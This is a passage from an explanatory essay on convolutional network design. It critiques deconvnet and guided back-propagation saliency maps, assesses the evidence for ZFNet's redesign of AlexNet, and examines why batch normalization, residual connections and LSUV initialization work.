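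They then examined a trained 16-layer VGG network. For an image of a cat, the deconvnet and guided back-propagation produced almost the same picture for the cat's class as for randomly chosen classes, while the gradient changed greatly. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the average difference between the pictures for two random classes was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient changed again, but the other two pictures hardly did.

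These results conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that even the gradient barely depends on the chosen unit. The two pairs of researchers may disagree partly because they judged similarity differently. Two gradient maps can look alike because they highlight the same blurry region, even when their individual pixel values differ.

Nie and colleagues called the recovery "partial" in trained networks. Both methods reproduced every fine detail of the image in an untrained VGG network, but in the trained one they kept only the patches that the learned filters responded to. To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues applied guided back-propagation to networks with trained weights in some layers and random weights in others. Training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the picture, while randomizing a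 late one changed it less. The picture therefore does depend on what the network has learned, mostly in its early filters.

### Tests with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. A picture that helps to explain or debug a trained network should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. In their main comparison, they tested the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, guided back-propagation and guided GradCAM. They did not test the deconvnet.

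"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, one block at a time, starting from the output. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from guided back-propagation and from guided GradCAM, which incorporates it, stayed the same even as the network lost everything it had learned. In a separate example, guided back-propagation gave virtually the same picture of a skeletal X-ray for a network trained to estimate the patient's age as for one with entirely random weights.

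A second test trained the network as usual but on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize them. On handwritten digits, guided back-propagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. Adebayo and colleagues compared such pictures to the output of an edge detector, which also traces the outlines of objects but without using a trained network. Someone who expects the network to respond to a bird is likely to accept an outline of the bird as an explanation.

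The analysis by Nie and colleagues suggests that a deconvnet with max pooling would also do badly on these tests. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) provide more direct evidence in *When Explanations Lie*. They tested eight methods that modify back-propagation, including the deconvnet and guided back-propagation, and found that for every method except DeepLIFT, the pictures did not depend on the parameters of later layers.

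Later researchers disputed parts of this verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the randomization test as a causal question in which other factors can distort the model's apparent effect. On custom tasks designed to address this, guided back-propagation and the plain gradient did equally well. This result weakens the case for ranking guided back-propagation below the gradient in general, but it does not account for the nearly identical pictures for different classes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still lists insensitivity to random weights as a key challenge for methods of this kind, and notes that existing theories explain individual behaviours but not the full range.

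The criticism applies most strongly to claims about the network's decisions. Zeiler and Fergus mainly described what activates a feature map, but they also wrote that their projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative. The later experiments give little reason to believe this second claim, at least for deep layers.

### Does the criticism affect the diagnosis of AlexNet?

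Zeiler and Fergus based their redesign on two kinds of pictures from AlexNet. The first-layer filters had gaps in the range of detail they covered. Projections from the second layer showed aliasing, which Zeiler and Fergus blamed on the stride of 4.

The criticism does not apply to the first kind of picture, a first-layer filter printed as an image. Making one requires no input photograph, switches or backward pass. Randomizing the first layer would turn the picture into noise, so the method would necessarily pass the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues. The remaining uncertainty is whether a filter that looks bad to a person harms the network's performance.

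The second-layer projections use the deconvnet, but under much more favourable conditions than the experiments that criticized it. Nie and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues projected class scores, and Mahendran and Vedaldi compared units in AlexNet's last pooling layer and output layer. A projection from layer 2 never passes through the later layers, so their having little effect on the picture doesn't matter here. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to examine the early filters and how they sample the image, and these shaped the pictures most in the experiment with partly random weights. They applied the same method to AlexNet and their redesigned network, so a general tendency of the method to redraw the image would have affected both sets of pictures.

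One remaining doubt is that the deconvnet can add a regular grid to the projection even if the second-layer feature contains none, because its backward pass has the same stride as the forward pass. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so each pixel away from the borders lies under 4, 6 or 9 filter positions, in a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The deconvnet adds up contributions from all these positions, which can produce the grid. With the 7-pixel filters and stride of 2 in the redesigned network, the numbers are 9, 12 and 16, and the pattern repeats every two pixels. Its grid would be finer and fainter, and the picture would look cleaner for that reason alone.

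Such a grid would be partly accurate, since pixels under more filter positions feed more units. But it would reflect uneven coverage rather than the loss of fine detail that aliasing implies. Nie and colleagues also saw texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures of a VGG network, whose filters have a stride of 1, and suggested that max pooling caused them. Zeiler and Fergus did not report a check that would separate artefacts of the projection from aliasing in the features, such as projecting from a network with the same stride and random filters. The first-layer filters are therefore stronger evidence of a fault in AlexNet than the second-layer projections.

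## From AlexNet to ZFNet: the change and its measured effect

After studying these pictures, Zeiler and Fergus gave AlexNet's first layer smaller filters and a shorter stride. The resulting network, which later researchers called ZFNet, made fewer errors than AlexNet. It also differed from AlexNet in ways that the pictures had not suggested, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from inspection.

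### What the pictures showed

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, with a stride of 4. AlexNet's designers gave no argument for the filter sizes in the later layers, according to *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* (2024).

When Zeiler and Fergus viewed the first-layer filters as images, they saw very high and very low frequencies with little in between. A high-frequency filter responds to detail that changes every pixel or two, such as thin stripes, and a low-frequency filter responds to broad areas of light or colour. Some filters also looked "dead", which usually means they had learned no clear pattern. Zeiler and Fergus did not count the dead filters or measure the frequencies, so this diagnosis is based on how the filters look.

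In their projections from AlexNet's second layer, Zeiler and Fergus saw aliasing, meaning false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too coarsely. They blamed the first layer's stride of 4.

### How a stride of 4 causes aliasing

Suppose an image contains uniform vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. An 11-pixel filter is wide enough to cover two of these stripes, so it can learn to detect them. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, its response would rise and fall every 5 pixels as cos(2πx/5), where x is the filter's position. With a stride of 4, the network computes the response only at every fourth position:

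| Position x, in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the stripes, cos(2πx/5) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| A wave four times as long, cos(2πx/20) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The two rows are identical, so the layers above receive the same values as they would from a slow wave that repeats every 20 pixels. The ReLU then sets the negative values to 0. In the resulting feature map, the stripes seem to come and go in broad bands, although they cover the image evenly.

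With a stride of 2, the responses at positions 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and 1. The slow wave would fall steadily from 1 to −1 over the same distance, so the two signals no longer look alike. In general, a stride of s can represent only patterns with a period of at least 2s pixels. This minimum is 8 pixels for AlexNet and 4 for the redesigned network.

The shorter stride reduces aliasing but doesn't eliminate it, because max pooling samples the feature map again at every second position. In this example, the pooled values in both networks jump between 1 and 0.31 even though the stripes are uniform. The false pattern repeats every 40 pixels in AlexNet and every 20 in the redesigned network.

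### The redesign

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. Each feature map grew from 55 by 55 values to 110 by 110, so the layer produced four times as many activations. The smaller filters limited the increase in computation, which would have been fourfold with 11 by 11 filters at the same stride.

ZFNet also increased the stride of the second layer from 1 to 2, a change that gets less attention in later accounts. Neighbouring units in the second layer are therefore 8 pixels apart in both networks, and the feature maps from there upwards are almost the same size. The redesign postpones the coarse sampling by one layer, and each second-layer unit covers a patch of the image 27 pixels wide instead of 51.

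The new pictures looked better. Zeiler and Fergus reported more distinctive first-layer filters, fewer dead ones and no visible aliasing in the second layer.

Zeiler and Fergus made another change after looking at the first layer during training and noticing that a few filters dominated the others. They capped the root mean square of each filter's weights (the square root of the average squared weight) at 0.1, ten times the scale of the initial weights. Whenever a filter exceeded the cap, they shrank all its weights to bring it back to 0.1. They called this crucial, especially in the first layer, where pixel values range from about −128 to 128.

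The cap follows more directly from inspection than the new stride does, because an oversized filter is visible in the picture and the cap limits its size. However, Zeiler and Fergus don't report an error rate for a network trained without the cap, or say whether they used it when they retrained AlexNet for comparison.

### The measured gain

Zeiler and Fergus first trained their own copy of AlexNet, whose error was within 0.1 percentage points of the published figure. Better training code is therefore unlikely to explain why the redesigned network did better. These are the errors in per cent:

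| Network | Top-1, validation | Top-5, validation | Top-5, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7 | 18.2 | – |
| AlexNet, retrained | 40.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Redesigned network | 38.4 | 16.5 | – |
| Redesigned network with wider middle layers | 37.5 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Five AlexNets combined, as published | 38.1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Five redesigned networks combined | 36.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
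| Five redesigned networks and the wider one combined | 36.0 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

The redesign reduced the top-5 error from 18.1% to 16.5%, a difference of about 800 of the 50,000 validation images. That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of images, though Zeiler and Fergus do not report how much the error varies between training runs. The best test error, 14.8%, was 1.6 points below AlexNet's, but it came from six networks instead of five, and one of the six was wider. With five networks each, the improvement was 1.1 points.

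The top-1 error on the training images fell from 35.1% to 33.1%, almost as much as on the validation images. The redesigned network therefore fit the training images better and did not just overfit less. This could be because its first layer loses less detail or because the network does more computation.

The gain did not clearly carry over to a different task. In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus kept the network's learned layers and trained only a new classifier on Caltech-101, a small collection of object photographs. With 30 training images per class, they reached 86.5% accuracy, plus or minus 0.5 points. They note that another group had reached 86.1% with DeCAF, a reproduction of the original AlexNet.

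### Other differences between the networks

The comparison is not a clean test of the diagnosis made from the pictures, because the networks differed in more than the first layer. The largest other change was to the connections between layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split AlexNet across two graphics processors, so in some layers each filter took input from only half of the feature maps in the layer below. Zeiler and Fergus trained on a single processor and replaced these split connections with dense ones, so that every filter took input from every map.

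Zeiler and Fergus write that AlexNet's split across two GPUs affected layers 3, 4 and 5. The filter sizes listed in *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* imply that it affected layers 2, 4 and 5 instead. Each filter in layer 2 takes input from 48 of the 96 maps below it, and each filter in layers 4 and 5 takes input from 192 of 384. Filters in layer 3 take input from all 256. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, give the same arrangement for CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet.

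The redesigned network also does more computation. The number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is the number of filter positions times the number of filters times the number of weights per filter. For the first layer, this gives

AlexNet: 55² × 96 × (11² × 3) ≈ 105 million

Redesigned network: 110² × 96 × (7² × 3) ≈ 171 million

The new first layer therefore needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications, even though it has fewer than half as many weights. The same calculation for the other layers, assuming that the redesigned network has no split connections at all, gives these figures in millions:

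| Layer | AlexNet | Redesigned network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 171 |
| 2 | 224 | 415 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 112 | 224 |
| 5 | 75 | 150 |
| Fully connected layers | 59 | 59 |
| Whole network | 724 | 1,168 |

The whole network also does about 1.6 times as much computation as AlexNet. Most of the increase comes from the dense connections, which add nearly six times as many multiplications as the new first layer does.

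It is unclear how much the dense connections reduced the error. Widening the middle layers more than tripled the computation in layers 3 to 5 but lowered the top-5 error by only 0.5 points. Dense connections add far less computation, so they may account for only a small part of the 1.6-point reduction. But widening usually helps less the wider a network already is, and the wider version was overfitting, with a top-1 error of 18.8% on the training set and 37.5% on the validation set. Dense connections could therefore have helped the narrower network more than this comparison suggests.

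Zeiler and Fergus could have separated these effects by changing only AlexNet's first layer, but none of the ten further variants in their paper does this. Those variants remove or resize layers in the two networks. Removing AlexNet's seventh layer, for example, lowered its top-5 accuracy by only 0.3 points. Each extra comparison was slow, since training the redesigned network took about 12 days on one processor, but changing only the first layer would have tested their main claim about architecture.

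### The 2013 ImageNet competition

According to the official table in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, Clarifai, a company whose only listed team member was Zeiler, won the 2013 competition. Zeiler and Fergus entered separately as team ZF and came third among the teams. Textbooks and lectures often name ZFNet as the winner instead. For example, lecture slides from Georgia Tech list "Zeiler & Fergus" among the winners, between AlexNet and VGG.

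| Entry | Top-5 test error (%) | Method described by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, with extra training data | 11.20 | Architecture chosen with the help of visualization |
| Clarifai, supplied data only | 11.74 | Same |
| Clarifai, one network | 12.54 | Same |
| National University of Singapore | 12.95 | Convolutional networks combined with older methods, with a correction of their outputs |
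| ZF | 13.51 | Several architectures, chosen with the help of visualization |
| Andrew Howard | 13.56 | More image transformations and several resolutions |
| OverFeat, seven networks | 14.18 | Predictions from many positions and scales |

The result is weaker evidence for visualization than it first appears. Clarifai and ZF, the only teams to credit visualization, came first and third, but both entries came from the same researcher, who had other skills and advantages besides the deconvnet. Howard didn't mention visualization in his description, and his error was only 0.04 points higher than ZF's, a difference of about 44 of the 100,000 test images.

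In its description, Clarifai wrote that a technique based on deconvolutional networks made it clearer why the model worked and that this led to "a powerful architecture", but didn't say what the pictures revealed or what changed as a result. The published redesign explains little of Clarifai's lead, since Clarifai's best single network had an error of 12.54%, compared with 16.1% for the best single network in the paper. Size doesn't explain the gap either, because Clarifai's network had 65 million parameters and the standard ZFNet has about 62 million by the same kind of calculation as above.

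*Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) describes the Clarifai system as only "partially detailed" in Zeiler and Fergus's paper. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged in 2014 that their model fell well short of the winner. The changes that gave Clarifai its lead may have come from further inspection or from ordinary tuning, but the system's published description is too short to tell which.

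Howard's own results are better documented. He kept AlexNet's architecture, except that he doubled the size of the fully connected layers, which hardly affected the top-5 error. He mainly changed how the network used the images. AlexNet's training had cropped each photograph to a central square, which discarded roughly 30% of the pixels. Howard took training patches from the whole photograph and randomly varied their brightness, contrast and colour. For each test image, he averaged predictions over 90 versions, which combined five crops, two mirror images, three scales and three views.

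In a single network with AlexNet's original layer sizes, the new treatment of the images reduced the top-5 validation error from 18.2% to 15.9%, a larger improvement than ZFNet's. Most of the improvement came from choosing better versions of each test image. The error was 17.4% with AlexNet's usual ten versions and 16.0% with ten better-chosen ones. Zeiler and Fergus pointed out that Howard's improvements could be combined with their redesign, so his result does not make theirs less useful. But it shows that an unaltered AlexNet, with the supposed fault in its first layer, could do better than the redesigned network did in its published test.

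Minerva-MSRA, a group from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities, also worried about lost detail. They thought that AlexNet's max pooling discarded too much low-level detail, so they added connections that skipped layers. Their description in ImageNet's table does not mention visualization. The entry with these connections had an error of 26.66%, compared with 21.67% for the team's best network. The poor result might have had other causes, but suspecting that AlexNet lost detail was evidently not enough to find a change that worked. The pictures may have helped Zeiler and Fergus single out the first layer's stride.

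### First layers after 2013

Designers did not settle on the ZFNet first layer, although many used it:

| Network | Year | First-layer filters | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 11 × 11 | 4 |
| ZFNet | 2013 | 7 × 7 | 2 |
| OverFeat, fast version | 2013 | 11 × 11 | 4 |
| OverFeat, accurate version | 2013 | 7 × 7 | 2 |
| VGG | 2014 | 3 × 3 | 1 |
| Networks with PReLU by He and colleagues | 2015 | 7 × 7 | 2 |
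| ResNet | 2015 | 7 × 7 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | 4 × 4 | 4 |

A New York University team that included Fergus built two versions of OverFeat, one with a stride chosen for speed and the other with a stride chosen for accuracy. Much of the later work made the same trade-off. Springenberg and colleagues also kept a stride of 4 in the first layer of the network without pooling that they trained on ImageNet in 2014.

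VGG took ZFNet's change furthest, with a stride of 1 in every convolutional layer. In *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network*, Sultana, Sufian and Dutta (2018) summarize the reasoning behind VGG's small filters, which depends on counting rather than on what any filter looks like. Three successive layers of 3 by 3 filters cover the same area as one layer of 7 by 7 filters, but they apply the activation function three times and need fewer weights (27C² instead of 49C², with C feature maps throughout).

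Sampling every pixel takes a lot of computation. VGG's first two layers alone need about 1.9 billion multiplications, more than the whole of ZFNet. That would hardly have been practical for AlexNet in 2012, so faster hardware probably explains some of the move to shorter strides.

The networks also became much more accurate for other reasons. In ImageNet's official 2014 results, VGG had an error of 7.33%, second only to GoogLeNet. A team called XYZ entered a "single ZF net" with an error of 12.38%, about four points lower than Zeiler and Fergus had published for a single network of this kind a year earlier. The table does not list XYZ's changes, but if the architecture was close to the original, improvements in training and testing reduced the error more than twice as much as the original redesign had.

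Researchers continued to make deconvnet pictures of these networks, but usually to explain improvements that others had already made. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) projected whole layers of AlexNet and a 16-layer VGG network back to pixels. They found that AlexNet kept more irrelevant background in its last convolutional layer than VGG did, and attributed this to VGG's greater depth, although the networks also differ in filter size and stride.

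ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, returned to a stride of 4, applying 4 by 4 filters without overlap. Its paper, "A ConvNet for the 2020s", reported no loss of accuracy when this layer replaced a ResNet-style first layer. A stride of 4 is therefore not always harmful, but it may still have been harmful in AlexNet, where pooling immediately after the first layer leaves the second layer with samples 8 pixels apart. The samples are 4 pixels apart in ConvNeXt, and also in ResNet after the pooling that follows its first layer.

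### Tests of stride and resolution

An experiment that changed only the first-layer stride would make the diagnosis easier to judge. Mishkin and colleagues came close in 2016, when they changed one feature at a time in an AlexNet-type network with 11 by 11 filters and a stride of 4. They tested activation functions, pooling, image size, network width and several other features, but not the first layer's filters or stride.

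Their comparison of pooling methods provides indirect evidence on this question. Methods that produced larger feature maps gave better accuracy, which they described as a trade-off between speed and performance. ZFNet also has larger maps than AlexNet after its first layer, so the additional positions might have improved its accuracy even if aliasing had never been a problem.

Mishkin and colleagues also trained CaffeNet (a variant of AlexNet), GoogLeNet and VGG on images 128 pixels wide instead of 224, and the accuracy of all three fell by about 6 points. Shrinking an image squeezes its details into fewer pixels, so if coarse sampling were AlexNet's main weakness, CaffeNet should have lost more accuracy than VGG, which samples every pixel. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because shrinking the images also removes detail that no stride could recover.

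Howard's high-resolution networks provide another indirect test. He took patches of 128 by 128 pixels from the training images and enlarged them to 224 by 224, a factor of 1.75, without changing AlexNet's first layer. The filters in that layer were then about 6.3 pixels wide on the original image and moved about 2.3 pixels at a time, very close to ZFNet's 7 and 2. Howard reported a top-5 error of 16.2% for one of these networks and 15.8% for one at normal resolution. Their top-1 errors were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.0%.

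Finer sampling by itself therefore brought no clear gain. But the comparison is not a fair test of the redesign, because enlarging the patches also made every object bigger for the later layers and left less of the scene in view. Howard also started the high-resolution networks from filters trained at normal resolution. The two kinds of network made different mistakes, and combining one of each gave a top-5 error of 14.5%, as low as combining five normal-resolution networks.

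*Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) reports that the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 ranged from 48.2% to 66.8%, depending on the strides chosen for its later blocks. This shows how sensitive a network can be to stride, but not that AlexNet's first-layer stride was wrong.

The size of the gain is not conclusive either. ZFNet's top-1 error was 2.1 points lower than the retrained AlexNet's. In tests by Mishkin and colleagues, reducing the learning rate linearly instead of in steps raised top-1 accuracy by 2.2 points, from 47.1% to 49.3%. Those tests used smaller images, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but a routine change to the training schedule produced a gain as large as ZFNet's.

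## Batch normalization and residual connections: control of signals built into the network

Batch normalization and residual connections, two designs from 2015, became standard parts of most deep image classifiers, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had changed the early layers of one network. Xavier and He initialization set the size of the signals only at the start of training, but the new designs act on the signals throughout. Together, these designs made the exact choice of starting weights much less important.

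### How batch normalization works

Gradient descent usually averages the gradient over a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, before each step. Batch normalization uses the same group to standardize each unit's total input. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, defined it as follows for a unit whose total inputs on m examples are s_1 to s_m:

μ = (1/m) Σ_i s_i

σ² = (1/m) Σ_i (s_i − μ)²

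ŝ_i = (s_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y_i = γ ŝ_i + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not the learning rate. The standardized inputs ŝ_i have mean 0 and variance 1. On their own, they would keep a sigmoid unit near the middle of its curve, where it is almost linear. The network therefore also learns a scale γ and a shift β for each unit, which can restore the original inputs if those work better. The unit then applies its activation function to y_i. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are computed over every position of a feature map in every image of the mini-batch. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace μ and σ², so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

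Suppose a unit's total inputs on four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, and the standardized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the weights were ten times smaller, the total inputs would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the standardized values would be the same. The size of the weights therefore doesn't affect the signal the layer passes up or the gradient it passes down. Drawing the initial weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, which caused trouble in deep VGG networks, would do little harm here.

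Normalization has to be part of the gradient calculation. Otherwise, a gradient step may raise a unit's bias, and subtracting the mean then cancels the change. The error stays the same, so the next step raises the bias again, and the bias grows without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up this way in their first experiments and solved the problem by back-propagating through the batch mean and variance.

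### The motive and the speed-up

Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the layers below it are updated. The layer must keep adapting to these changes, which can also push units into saturation in a sigmoid network. They reasoned that training would go faster if the distributions stayed fixed. *Efficient Backprop* had shown in 1998 that networks learn faster when their inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Ioffe and Szegedy drew on this result and applied the same normalization to every layer.

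Ioffe and Szegedy inspected activations mainly to check their idea that keeping layer inputs steadier would speed up training. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units on MNIST, with and without batch normalization, and plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the input to one typical unit over 50,000 steps. The percentiles drifted a great deal in the ordinary network and stayed much steadier in the normalized one, which also learned faster. But standardizing a unit's input steadies it almost by definition, so the plot could not show that the steadiness caused the faster learning.

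The main test was on ImageNet, with a variant of GoogLeNet called Inception. The accuracies here are for the network's first guess on a single crop of each validation image:

| Network | Learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% (millions) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 | 72.2 |
| With batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 | 72.7 |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 | 73.0 |
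| Same, higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 | 74.8 |
| Same as the third row, with sigmoid units | 0.0075 | – | 69.8 |

Batch normalization alone cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.3. *all you need is a good init* reports that it added 30% more computation per step, so training time fell by a factor closer to 1.8. The fourteenfold speed-up in Ioffe and Szegedy's abstract also depended on a higher learning rate that fell faster, weaker weight decay, better shuffling and milder distortion of the images, and the removal of dropout and local response normalization. The higher learning rate was the most important of these changes, and batch normalization made it possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold in the original network, without batch normalization, its weights grew beyond the largest number the computer could represent.

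The last row is relevant to Glorot and Bengio's case against the sigmoid. Without batch normalization, the sigmoid version of Inception never did better than chance, which is 0.1% accuracy with 1,000 classes. With batch normalization, its accuracy came within about 3 percentage points of the ReLU version's. An ensemble of six normalized networks had a top-5 test error of 4.82%, slightly below the 4.94% of the PReLU networks.

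### Adding the shift back on purpose

Other researchers soon accepted the explanation along with the method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, describes internal covariate shift as an important problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had identified, and proposes another way to remove it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalization helps training by steadying the distributions of layer inputs. They trained a VGG-type network on CIFAR-10, and it reached a test accuracy of 83% with batch normalization and 80% without. They plotted the inputs to its layers during training and found that the distributions were only marginally steadier in the normalized network.

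They then deliberately created a shift by adding random noise after each batch-normalization layer. The noise had a mean other than 0 and a variance other than 1, and its distribution changed at every step. This made the activations less stable than in an ordinary network without normalization, but the noisy network still trained better than the ordinary one, and almost as well as one with batch normalization and no added noise. Adding the same noise to the ordinary network stopped it from training at all.

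That last result is consistent with part of the original account. Each batch-normalization layer restandardizes the disturbed signal from the layer below, which is probably why the normalized network tolerated the noise. Batch normalization may therefore protect a network against large shifts. But if it sped up training by keeping distributions steady, the noise should have removed most of the benefit, and it removed almost none.

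Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of the shift more relevant to learning. They computed the gradient for one layer's weights, updated all the layers below it, and computed the gradient again. A large difference means that updating the lower layers changed how this layer's weights should be adjusted. By this measure, batch normalization left the shift about the same or increased it. In a 25-layer linear network without batch normalization, the two gradients hardly differed. Adding batch normalization made them almost uncorrelated, yet the network learned far better.

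### A smoother error surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by making the error change more smoothly as the weights change, rather than by reducing covariate shift. At various points in training, they moved the weights different distances along the gradient and measured the error and the gradient at each new position. In the network without batch normalization, the error varied widely, especially early on, and the gradient changed nearly a hundred times as much as in the network with it. When the error changes smoothly, the gradient at the start of a step is still roughly correct at the end, so gradient descent can safely take larger steps. This fits the much higher learning rates that Ioffe and Szegedy could use.

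They supported this account with a proof for a single batch-normalization layer. Let g_i be the derivative of the error with respect to a unit's total input on example i, and let g and ĝ be the vectors of these derivatives without and with normalization. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [ ‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σ_i g_i)² − (1/m)(Σ_i g_i ŝ_i)² ]

The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would move all the inputs up or down together, and the second is the part that would stretch or shrink them. Normalization would cancel both changes, so it removes both parts from the gradient. The factor in front reduces the gradient further only if σ is larger than γ, and Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice.

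Santurkar and colleagues also replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average or largest absolute activation. These versions trained about as well as batch normalization and smoothed the error surface to a similar degree, even though the distributions shifted more than they did without normalization. They suggested that the benefit of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

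Their evidence against the old explanation is stronger than their evidence for the new one. In the noise experiment, they changed the supposed cause and saw almost no effect. They showed that smoothness accompanies fast training and proved a bound for one layer, but they did not vary smoothness alone. A year later, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, still found no general consensus on why normalization helps to train residual networks.

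Ioffe and Szegedy saw activations drift, concluded that the drift slowed training, and developed batch normalization, which worked very well. The drift was real but probably not the main reason training was slow. The success of a fix is therefore weak evidence that the researchers understood the problem. The same caution applies to Glorot and Bengio's largely untested explanation of the sigmoid's top layer.

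### The degradation problem

By late 2015, careful initialization and batch normalization had largely solved the problem of getting networks with tens of layers to start learning. But deeper networks often performed worse than shallower ones, as had already happened with the 30-layer rectifier network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) called this the degradation problem.

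"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compared plain networks, which simply stack one layer on another, with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had higher training error as well as higher test error, so overfitting was not the cause of the higher test error. The paper reported the same pattern on ImageNet with 18 and 34 layers. Training for three times as many steps did not remove it.

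He and colleagues concluded that vanishing signals, the obvious explanation, were unlikely to be the cause. These plain networks used both He initialization and batch normalization, which keeps the forward signals from vanishing. The researchers also checked the back-propagated gradients and found that their norms, or overall sizes, were healthy. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, but left that question for later work.

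Inspecting the gradients was useful because it ruled out the familiar explanation that they were vanishing. If they had been, the natural response would have been another rule for setting the starting weights. The check was limited, though, because He et al. gave no figures for the gradient norms, and a gradient of normal size can still point in an unhelpful direction.

### A remedy from a construction argument

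The remedy, residual connections, came from a thought experiment. Adding 36 layers that each pass their input on unchanged would turn a trained 20-layer network into a 56-layer network with the same predictions. The best 56-layer network must therefore have a training error at least as low as the 20-layer one. Since training the 56-layer network by gradient descent gives a higher error, gradient descent must be failing to find a solution that exists. Kaiming He and colleagues inferred that a stack of non-linear layers might have trouble learning to pass its input on unchanged.

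They therefore made this the default. A residual block computes

y = x + F(x)

where F usually consists of two or three layers of weights and x reaches the output through a shortcut connection. To leave the input unchanged, the block only has to push the weights in F towards 0. Otherwise F learns the difference, or residual, between the input and the desired output. When x and y have the same size, the shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation.

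The shortcut also gives the gradient a direct route. For a single number x, the derivative of the block is 1 + F′(x), so each backward step through a block multiplies the gradient by a number close to 1 when F′(x) is small.

The comparison on ImageNet is unusually clean because the plain and residual networks had the same depth, width and number of weights. These are the top-1 validation errors in per cent:

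| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up training but made almost no difference to the final error. At 34 layers, they reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points, and the deeper network now had the lower error. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a 152-layer network that needed less computation than VGG-19 and had a top-5 validation error of 4.49%. An ensemble of six residual networks of different depths had a top-5 test error of 3.57% and won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

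Kaiming He and colleagues also measured the standard deviation of each layer's output, before the activation function, in the trained networks. It was generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in the deeper residual networks, where each layer changed the signal less. This supported the idea that the best blocks change their input only slightly, but they made the measurement after designing the block.

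### Setting weights from measured activations

Mishkin and Matas turned inspection itself into an initialization procedure in *all you need is a good init*. They called it layer-sequential unit-variance initialization, or LSUV. It starts from orthogonal weight matrices and then works through the layers from the first to the last:

1. Run a mini-batch through the network and measure the variance of the current layer's output.
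2. Divide the layer's weights by the square root of that variance.
3. Repeat until the variance is close enough to 1, then go on to the next layer.

LSUV took between one and five repetitions per layer. Unlike the Xavier and He rules, it works for any kind of layer because it measures the variance instead of predicting it. Mishkin and Matas described it as similar to batch normalization applied only once, before training.

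On CIFAR-10, a 17-layer network with maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, reached 93.94% accuracy with LSUV, compared with 92.98% with batch normalization and 91.75% with Xavier weights. The orthogonal matrices alone gave 93.78%, so rescaling the weights by the measured variances added very little here. With ReLU units, batch normalization did better than LSUV, at 92.60% against 92.11%. With sigmoid units, the network failed to learn under every initialization tested.

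The results on ImageNet were also mixed. LSUV raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 67.2% to 68.0%. In CaffeNet, it shortened the initial plateau from 0.5 epochs to 0.05, but the final accuracy was 1.3% lower than with the usual initial weights, a drop Mishkin and Matas could not explain.

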